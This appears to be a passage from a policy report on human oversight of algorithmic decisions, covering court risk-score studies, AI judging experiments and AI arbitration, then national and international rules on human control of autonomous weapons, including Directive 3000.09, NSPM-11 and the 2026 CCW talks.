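American courts were using algorithms to produce risk scores well before chatbots. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, usually from facts such as age and criminal record. Courts record the scores, the decisions and what defendants did next, so researchers can study judges' responses to risk scores on a larger scale than is yet possible for AI-written drafts.

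The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its formula secret. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence, and that the report containing the score must include a warning about the score's weaknesses.

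These limits are difficult to enforce. The trial judge in *Loomis* said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and no appeals court can test such a statement. A judge can sincerely list several other reasons for a sentence and still have been influenced by the COMPAS score. Researchers have to compare many cases to detect that influence.

Virginia introduced risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges departed from the scores most systematically for young defendants. Youth raises the score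 because young people reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency.

The judges may have known that the young defendants were risky but treated them leniently because they thought them less blameworthy. A study that measured only reoffending would count that leniency as a mistake. Judges who override a score for this reason are pursuing a different aim rather than correcting its prediction, so better software would not settle the disagreement.

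A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without a cash payment became the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the new default more closely, which widened the statewide racial gap in initial bail decisions.

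Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that the law increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The study found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for regional trends, so the disparity Albright found in bail decisions may not have affected who stayed in jail. Still, Albright's result is a warning that the power to correct the software's mistakes can also let in the reviewer's own bias, and requiring a reason did not prevent this.

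The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk score in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that predicts whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. The county used it to recommend either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found that the score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

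The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases without the score and about 25% with it, so seeing the score made the judge slightly more likely to agree with the tool. In most cases where the judge saw the score and still disagreed, the decision was more lenient than the recommendation. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the tool automatically would generally have been worse than letting the judge decide, with or without the score.

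The judge was right to keep the final say but gained nothing measurable from the AI's advice. This is a little surprising, because people who were better than the AI usually benefited from working with it in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. One county's experience with a simple scoring tool may not apply elsewhere, and certainly not to a language model that reads the whole case file.

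### Can an AI decide cases correctly?

Researchers have also given AI models the same cases as real judges and compared the decisions. *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's first such study, used AI to repeat an experiment originally run on 31 US federal judges, who had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant was more sympathetic in some versions of the case, and the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent in some versions but not in others.

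Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, with an experiment that 61 federal judges had taken part in. The task was to decide which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. The Dane County researchers also tested a language model on the bail cases from their trial.

| Test | What "correct" meant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal | No answer counted as correct; the test measured what influenced the decision | The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy |
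| GPT-5 on a car accident | The outcome that legal doctrine required | The model was right every time, the judges about half the time |
| A language model on bail in Dane County | A decision that matched the defendant's later conduct | The model was less accurate than the judge |

GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, achieved an impressive perfect score in the experiment, where it was given the facts and asked a question with a settled legal answer. Many of the errors in the Neals and Wingate orders, however, concerned who the parties were and what they had said. A model can apply the law correctly and still reach the wrong result if it works from a false summary of the evidence.

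The first experiment also shows why accuracy can't settle who should decide. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but couldn't get GPT-4o to respond to sympathy as the judges had. Someone who wants judges to apply precedent consistently would prefer the model, while someone who thinks a judge should be able to soften a harsh rule might prefer the human judges. But sympathy could also favour defendants who are merely likeable. In the car accident case, by contrast, by the experiment's standard a judge reviewing GPT-5's answers could only have made them worse.

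### AI clerks in Los Angeles and AI arbitrators

In 2026, Los Angeles County started a pilot in which AI helps judges draft rulings in some cases. In *Beyond chatbots*, an article on such projects, California trial judge Schwartz (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know whether judges will independently evaluate the briefs, the evidence and the AI's work. Early reporting on the state's pilots did not show courts publicly addressing these questions. Judges' review of the AI's work is therefore the least documented part of the pilot, although it matters most to the people whose cases are involved.

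Judges are interested in AI largely because of their heavy workloads. Schwartz has about 930 civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time, while a federal judge might have 350 cases and several clerks. A judge who worked 1,800 hours a year would have about two hours for each of 930 cases, including hearings. AI could free some of that time for reading evidence, but courts might then give each judge more cases, leaving even less time to check drafts. Schwartz wants courts to measure accuracy, appeal outcomes and judges' workload as they introduce these tools. Recording how often judges change AI drafts, and what they change, would also help.

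Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers disputes outside the courts, launched an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises their claims and lets them correct the summary before it drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

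Letting the parties correct the summary is a sensible addition to human review. In the rent dispute described earlier, the tenant would probably have noticed that the summary left out the email about the heating, even if a busy judge did not. But the arbitrator still sees the AI's proposed decision before making their own, so the process does nothing to prevent anchoring. The association defends the service largely by citing savings in time and cost, which don't show how often arbitrators reject or rewrite a draft.

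Courts generally allow only narrow challenges to an arbitration award, so in that respect an arbitrator's review of AI output matters more than a trial judge's. Some challenges based on serious errors still succeed. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an award that relied on nonexistent authorities. Charlotin lists four invented cases and one invented scholarly work, and names the arbitrator as the apparent user of AI.

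## What do national rules require of armed forces that use AI?

The leading military powers say people must keep control of weapons that use AI, but their published rules leave room for weapons that attack targets nobody has individually approved. The most detailed rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

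American officials sometimes describe this standard as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive for the claim that autonomous capabilities have always had a human operator "in the loop". That phrase doesn't appear in the directive, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, and sets out how officials can approve such a weapon.

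### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and decide exactly when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. An *autonomous* weapon can select targets itself. This category includes *operator-supervised* weapons, which a human "on the loop" can stop before they do unacceptable damage.

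An operator can select a group of targets instead of a single one, but the group has to be specific. An officer who sends a missile against a formation of four enemy tanks on a certain ridge has selected the targets. If the order is instead to hit any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, the missile selects the targets.

Some homing missiles are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons because they lock on to a target only after launch. The directive classifies them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. A weapon's category therefore depends on how troops intend to use it, as well as on what it can do.

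None of these definitions mentions AI. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected AI to play a growing role but pointed out that some autonomous weapons will not use it. Conversely, much military AI is not part of a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. The directive also excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and cyberspace capabilities.

The directive's exclusion of cyber operations is broad. Its tests and approvals would not apply to software that traced an intrusion to a foreign server and automatically disabled that server, even if no human approved the action. The directive does cover other force that involves no explosion or impact, such as electronic jamming. Cyber operations remain subject to other law and policy.

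### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while the planners of an air strike may have a week. But a standard this loose is hard to fail, because a commander can exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to launch a weapon, and then leave each attack to the weapon.

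The wording also puts most of the burden on designers. Weapons must be designed to *allow* people to exercise judgement, much as Article 14 of the EU AI Act tells suppliers to make oversight possible. Several other provisions deal with the people who use the weapons:

- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.
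- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement.
- The controls must make sense to a trained operator, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources.

These provisions address two weaknesses of nominal review, lack of skill and lack of information, but do little about lack of time. The directive sets no minimum time for considering a target and no limit on how many targets one operator may handle, so an operator could be too busy to use even excellent controls.

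### Testing and approval

Weapons must undergo realistic tests against an opponent who adapts and tries to defeat them. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour. If a system uses AI, they must also confirm that the department can reprogram the software quickly. After a weapon enters service, the department collects data on it and tests later changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features.

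The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a human in the loop during an attack, but a designer can comply by making the weapon stop without operator input.

The goal is to reduce *unintended engagements*, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, to "acceptable levels". The directive adds that this does not mean eliminating risk by never firing. Accepting some risk is reasonable for a weapon, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves officials to develop thresholds. It also does not require anyone to measure how often operators catch a system's mistakes or how often they wrongly overrule it, although the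 value of human review depends on both rates.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. At the first stage, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing. At the second, they need a completed legal review and evidence that the controls, tactics and training allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. A substantial change to the algorithm, mission or set of targets requires repeating the whole process.

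Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

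The exemption removes the senior review but leaves the other duties in place, including testing and legal review.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The defence law for fiscal 2025 already required reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, adds a requirement to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, the system and the expected duration. Because the notice comes after the decision, Congress may learn of a weapon that troops are already using. The requirement also covers any successor to the directive. But if a new version exempted more weapons from review, the department would need fewer waivers and Congress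 would receive fewer notices.

### Three systems under the directive

The directive treats an air-defence gun, a loitering munition and a targeting program differently, although all three help to decide what to attack.

| | Air-defence gun on a ship | Loitering munition that finds its own target | Software that only recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category** | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon, or not a weapon at all |
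| **Must a person select each target?** | No | No | Yes, if it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon |
| **Senior review?** | No, while it engages only equipment in defence of the ship | Yes, before development and before use | No |
| **Main point of human judgement** | Switching the gun on, watching it and stopping it | Choosing the area, time and type of target | Accepting or rejecting a recommendation |

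A crew switches on an anti-missile gun when it expects an attack. The gun detects incoming missiles, chooses which to shoot first and fires, while an operator watches and can stop it. Nobody approves each shot, and the directive doesn't require anyone to. This seems sensible, because a missile would kill the crew before it finished deliberating. The gun is exempt from senior review as long as it engages only equipment. If the army mounted the same gun at a base and let it fire at people approaching the fence, it would need that review.

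A **loitering munition** is an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target. One might search a square ten kilometres across for two hours and dive at any mobile radar of a certain model. A model of radar is a class of target, so this munition would be autonomous and need both approvals. Adding a mode in which the operator confirms each target wouldn't avoid the review as long as the autonomous mode remained.

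Once the weapon has passed review, a commander can launch it without anyone looking at the particular radar it attacks. Reviewers must first check that its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, but they may do this years before the launch. If the radar is parked beside a clinic, the clinic's protection depends on what the commander knew at launch and what the software can recognise.

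Recommendation software might rank 200 buildings as possible targets, some of which an officer then approves for a strike. If the software is part of a weapon, the directive allows it to suggest targets without senior review, so long as the operator keeps control of the selection. If it runs on a headquarters computer and sends its results to planners, the department can treat it as something other than a weapon, in which case the directive doesn't apply.

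The directive requires the least scrutiny for this program of the three, on the assumption that a person makes the real decision. That assumption fails if the officer's review is only a formality. The directive doesn't specify what keeping "control" of the selection involves, so an officer who approves every building on the list in ten minutes may satisfy it. Maven, which reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target, is software of this general kind.

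Under a CSIS proposal to close the gap, software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated. A broader definition would bring targeting software under the directive's testing rules, but it might not trigger senior review on its own, because software that leaves the final selection to an operator would still be semi-autonomous.

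### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose main aims are to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence and to stop suppliers from disabling systems that the military depends on.

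The memorandum gives little detail about what the new directive should contain. The update must take account of rapid progress in AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy. The public text does not specify whether the department should keep, strengthen or drop "appropriate levels of human judgment". The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", but defines this as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which describes a human on the loop. It also makes commanders accountable, though the obligations listed there concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties.

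The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it, and no revised directive seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide. Meanwhile, the department has continued its work on the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the department's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The article's milestones don't include a new weapons directive.

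NSPM-11 also rescinded President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance included the 2024 framework that protected the human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent rule, but it orders a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, either of which could contain one.

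Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism has some merit, because the memorandum's orders to speed up adoption are much more specific than its promises of oversight. But NSPM-11 didn't repeal Directive 3000.09, and it orders new methods for testing AI.

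Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the revision. The 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology, and he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They probably do, since an unreliable weapon endangers its own side, but a weapon's reliability does not ensure sound judgement in its use. A missile can work as intended and still hit a school because the target list is out of date. Horowitz also thinks Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law.

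### What Congress is considering

Five days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would make the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process legal requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A future president or defence secretary could then no longer remove them by rewriting a directive. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not an attempt to stop autonomous weapons.

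It also spells out more of what human judgement needs. Systems would have to:

- allow operators to supervise them, and to intervene or terminate their operation
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give the people in control adequate data for monitoring
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

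On a strict reading, the power to intervene would go well beyond the directive. The loitering munition might need a working link to its operator throughout its flight, which an enemy could jam. But one of the bills behind the draft, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), refers to the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could therefore argue that its munition's design makes intervention inappropriate. Even the strict reading would only put a human on the loop, able to stop an attack but not required to approve it.

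After a strike like the one on Minab, target-selection records would help investigators find out which image or database entry led the software to recommend a building. But these records would mainly show what the system did. To find out whether an officer had checked the recommendation, investigators would also need a record of what the officer saw and how long the officer spent on it.

The near misses in the repository could be even more useful, because a count of accidents includes only the errors that people failed to stop. Adding the errors they did stop would give the department a first estimate of how often its operators catch mistakes, although crews might report only some near misses.

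The draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected and rarely fail. The Arms Control Association notes that the same year's budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If both went through, the office would have to do more testing with far fewer people.

NOTUS reports that the draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates appropriate levels of human judgement, but that it does not describe what this judgement would look like. The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The revision would bring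 software that builds target lists under the directive even if the department didn't consider it a weapon. For the kind of error reported at Minab, the House provision could matter more than any rule about autonomous weapons.

None of this was law by early December. The full House passed its version on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December that draws on the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day but had not settled all their differences. Negotiators often change or drop provisions at this stage, so what Congress enacts may not match the committee's June draft.

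### Nuclear weapons

Human control of nuclear weapons has unusually wide support, but in the United States it depends mostly on policy. In the defence law for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This declaration doesn't make any particular use of AI illegal, and NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 framework, which contained a more explicit instruction to agencies to keep a human in the loop.

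The Senate committee's draft would go further and ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The case for it is strong because a mistaken launch could kill millions and nobody could reverse it, so even a very accurate system would have to be right every time. A president may have only minutes to respond to an apparent attack, but the ban would not remove any capability that the United States is known to rely on.

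The ban would still allow AI to detect an apparent attack, estimate its size, recommend a response and help choose the targets. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited the use of AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left that provision out. A president who had six minutes to decide and relied on an AI's assessment would formally make the decision, but might have no independent way to check the assessment. Stanislav Petrov faced the same problem with the false missile warning of 1983.

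Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had made this commitment jointly with the United States. The statement is not a treaty, provides no means of verification and doesn't explain what human control requires. It may still be useful as a public standard, because a government that automated its launch decisions would be breaking its leader's word. Like the proposed American ban, it covers the decision itself but not how much AI may shape the information behind it.

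### Britain, France and China

The EU AI Act excludes purely military systems, so European armed forces mainly follow national policy and international law. Britain, which is outside the EU, has its own policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2022. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. The loitering munition could therefore be acceptable without anyone approving the radar it hits, as in the United States.

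Unlike the United States, Britain has no official definition of autonomous weapons. The government has declined to adopt one, although a House of Lords committee urged it to in 2023. Without a definition it is harder to tell which weapons need special scrutiny, but a definition can also leave gaps. In the United States, software that recommends targets can fall outside Directive 3000.09. In Britain such software is covered, because the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout defence and not just in weapons. JSP 936 also requires each defence organisation to have a senior officer responsible for AI.

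France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning systems that could change their own rules of operation and act outside human command. It permits partially autonomous ones if commanders define the mission and set limits on targets, time and place. The defence ministry's ethics committee explained the distinction in a 2021 opinion.

France's position sounds stricter than the American one largely because the two countries define autonomy differently. A munition that searches for radars inside a fixed area for two hours is autonomous under the American definition, but may be only partially autonomous under the French one because it cannot change its own orders. France can therefore renounce "fully autonomous" weapons and still use some that the Pentagon would send to senior review.

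China also urged countries, in a 2021 position paper on military AI, to keep weapon systems under human control and to make sure that people remain responsible for their use. But in UN talks it has described as unacceptable only those autonomous weapons that are all of the following: lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn to exceed what people expect of them. Adding a way to call off the attack would take the loitering munition out of this group.

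China has published these positions for other governments to read, but no Chinese equivalent of Directive 3000.09 is publicly known. The American directive is public, so outsiders can see which officials must approve a weapon and what they must verify, even if the results stay secret. They can't tell which officer in the People's Liberation Army would approve a similar munition or what tests it would have to pass.

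## What have states agreed about human control of autonomous weapons?

Governments broadly accept that weapons that choose their own targets need some human control, but no treaty requires it. In September 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed on a non-binding text calling for "control and human judgment". In November they gave themselves 2027 and 2028 to develop it into an international instrument, without deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

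The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any country, including those most likely to build autonomous weapons, can block a proposal that all the others support. The advantage of this rule is that any text that passes has the formal support of the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined the landmine ban.

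A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) does the drafting. The parties set it up in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and despite its name it consists of national delegations. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the group's last session. That wording let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there should be one.

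### "Meaningful" or "context-appropriate"

Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ask for *meaningful human control*. In recent years, governments have mostly discussed *context-appropriate human judgement and control* instead. According to the United Nations transcript, Sweden told the group on 1 September 2026 that this phrase was already a compromise.

Neither phrase has an agreed definition or requires a human in the loop. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, accepts that meaningful control doesn't mean constant direct control. It argues that the level of control must always be sufficient, though the measures that achieve it can vary. A government could read "context-appropriate" as allowing the level of control to fall, for example when an enemy jams the link to the operator.

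The group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives the compromise phrase some practical content. Take the loitering munition described earlier, which searches a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attacks any radar of a certain model. Under the draft, the state using it should make sure that the commander can:

- **know the type of target**, and anticipate what an attack on it will do
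- **limit the operation** by area, duration and the number of attacks the munition may make by itself
- **intervene** by deactivating it in time, or else use a munition that destroys or deactivates itself.

A person would also have to assess whether the attack was legal, and the munition could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

The duty to intervene is weakened by allowing self-destruction as an alternative. A munition with no radio link could comply by destroying itself after two hours. If an ambulance parked beside the target radar ten minutes after launch, the commander could not stop the attack.

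Ireland tried to close this gap in September by proposing that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation, so that one decision before launch could not replace human judgement indefinitely. Germany supported most of the proposal but worried that "throughout the operation" implied constant oversight. A strict duty to intervene would also amount to a ban on some weapons because, as India pointed out, they cannot be deactivated in time.

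### What changed between December and September

In diplomatic drafts, square brackets mark wording that states still dispute. The December draft had only one bracketed phrase, which made its definition of these weapons apply only within the CCW and the document itself. The passage on human control had no brackets, but it wasn't settled because, under the draft's opening note, no part had consensus until the whole text did.

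The drafts had already become weaker on human control by then. Digital Watch notes that a November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft prohibited weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It described human control only as "needed".

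In March 2026 the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations rejected this as too weak. Before the final session, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested reversing the word order to "control and human judgment".

In the new word order, "human" no longer modifies "control". The United States welcomed the change and noted that weapons have used automated controls for decades. Portugal objected that control might then operate without a human in the loop. To balance the change, the chair proposed adding that human beings exercise this control "directly or indirectly".

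The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists several late deletions and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Other changes appear in the transcripts and earlier drafts.

| | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human role** | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgment" |
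| **Law that applies** | International law, especially the laws of war | Narrowed to the law of armed conflict |
| **Ethical considerations** | Due regard for them | Removed |
| **Design and development** | Covered | References removed |
| **Making or transferring unlawful systems** | States must refrain, with narrow exceptions | Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| **Number of autonomous attacks** | Limited | Chair proposed dropping the limit |
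| **Defined perimeter, military objects only** | Included | Gone from the July draft |
| **Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability** | Not named | Added by July, then removed |

The last deletion may weaken human control the most. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had described adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful control. A commander can limit a munition to two hours and a ten-kilometre square, but if nobody can predict what it will mistake for a radar, those limits only restrict when and where it can hit the wrong target.

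The narrower legal scope matters if a police force or border guard uses autonomous weapons in peacetime. Human rights law would then govern their use, and it is much stricter about killing than the law of war. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons.

The agreed definition is fairly broad. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Much like the Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons, it excludes weapons for which a person has chosen the specific target or group of targets, but includes those that pick their own targets within a class. Software that only recommends targets to a person, like Maven, seems to fall outside the definition.

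### Is existing law enough?

Everyone in the talks accepts that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether these duties already provide enough protection when a machine picks the target.

Russia sees no convincing reason for additional bans or restrictions on autonomous weapons. In a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate argued that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own methods of control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States has objected that "human control" is a new term that existing law doesn't require and that states interpret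 differently. It would prefer to spell out the existing rules and list measures that help implement them.

Turkey gave a more technical version of the argument. An unwritten rule becomes binding custom only when states consistently follow it and believe the law obliges them to, and Turkey doesn't think human control meets those conditions yet. Some practical objections are also reasonable. The Czech delegation noted that a system defending against many incoming threats may have to attack many times in a very short time, so a low cap on attacks could defeat its purpose.

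Supporters of a treaty reply that the law was written for human decisions. In March, Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present needs, rather than whether its wording already appears in the laws of war. Ireland's main concern was time. A judgement made before launch becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates, because civilians move and soldiers surrender. The older rules don't specify when that judgement stops being valid.

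The ICRC wants to add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces or armed groups would acquire them. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank's status is much less likely to change than that of a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but not when it carries civilians again in the afternoon.

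The United States is right that human control is not an established legal standard, but that is as much a reason to write a rule as to leave one out. Its complaint that the term is vague would be more persuasive if it had supported a short list of mandatory measures, which would have fixed the term's meaning. It preferred a longer list from which states could choose.

### The November 2026 conference

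The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, told the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist.

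Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law is sufficient. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Lex International, which funds campaign work, had also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

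Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate does commit states to drafting an instrument, whereas the previous one covered only its elements. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so the same countries can block a binding protocol.

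Supporters could negotiate the text outside the CCW, as governments did with the landmine ban. That would remove the veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

### Why a treaty would be hard to verify

A drone may need an operator's approval before it attacks a tank it has found. A software change could remove that requirement while leaving the drone's camera, processor, radio and explosive the same. Arms inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but they could take such a drone apart without learning whether its owner lets it attack without approval.

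Access to the software would only partly solve the problem. Inspectors might confirm that one version waits for approval, but the army could install another the next day. To investigate a particular attack, inspectors would need to know which version was running and what the operator did. Armies have good reason to keep this information secret, because an enemy could use it to deceive or jam the weapon. Turkey put on record that it does not read the September report as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. The December draft provided for states to investigate incidents internally, with no outside inspection.

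Under the new definition, a country can no longer exempt a drone just by declaring that it was designed for attacks with human approval. But the drone still falls outside the definition if a person chose the specific target, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a person did.

Limits on targets would be somewhat easier to check. If a treaty allowed autonomous attacks only on tanks, radars and similar objects, and a drone hit a bus, journalists could photograph the wreck. But the government could answer that an operator, rather than the drone, had picked the bus. Egypt defended the limit on the number of attacks as one of the draft's few "quantifiable and verifiable safeguards", but this limit has the same weakness, because observers might count a drone's strikes without knowing how many a person had approved.

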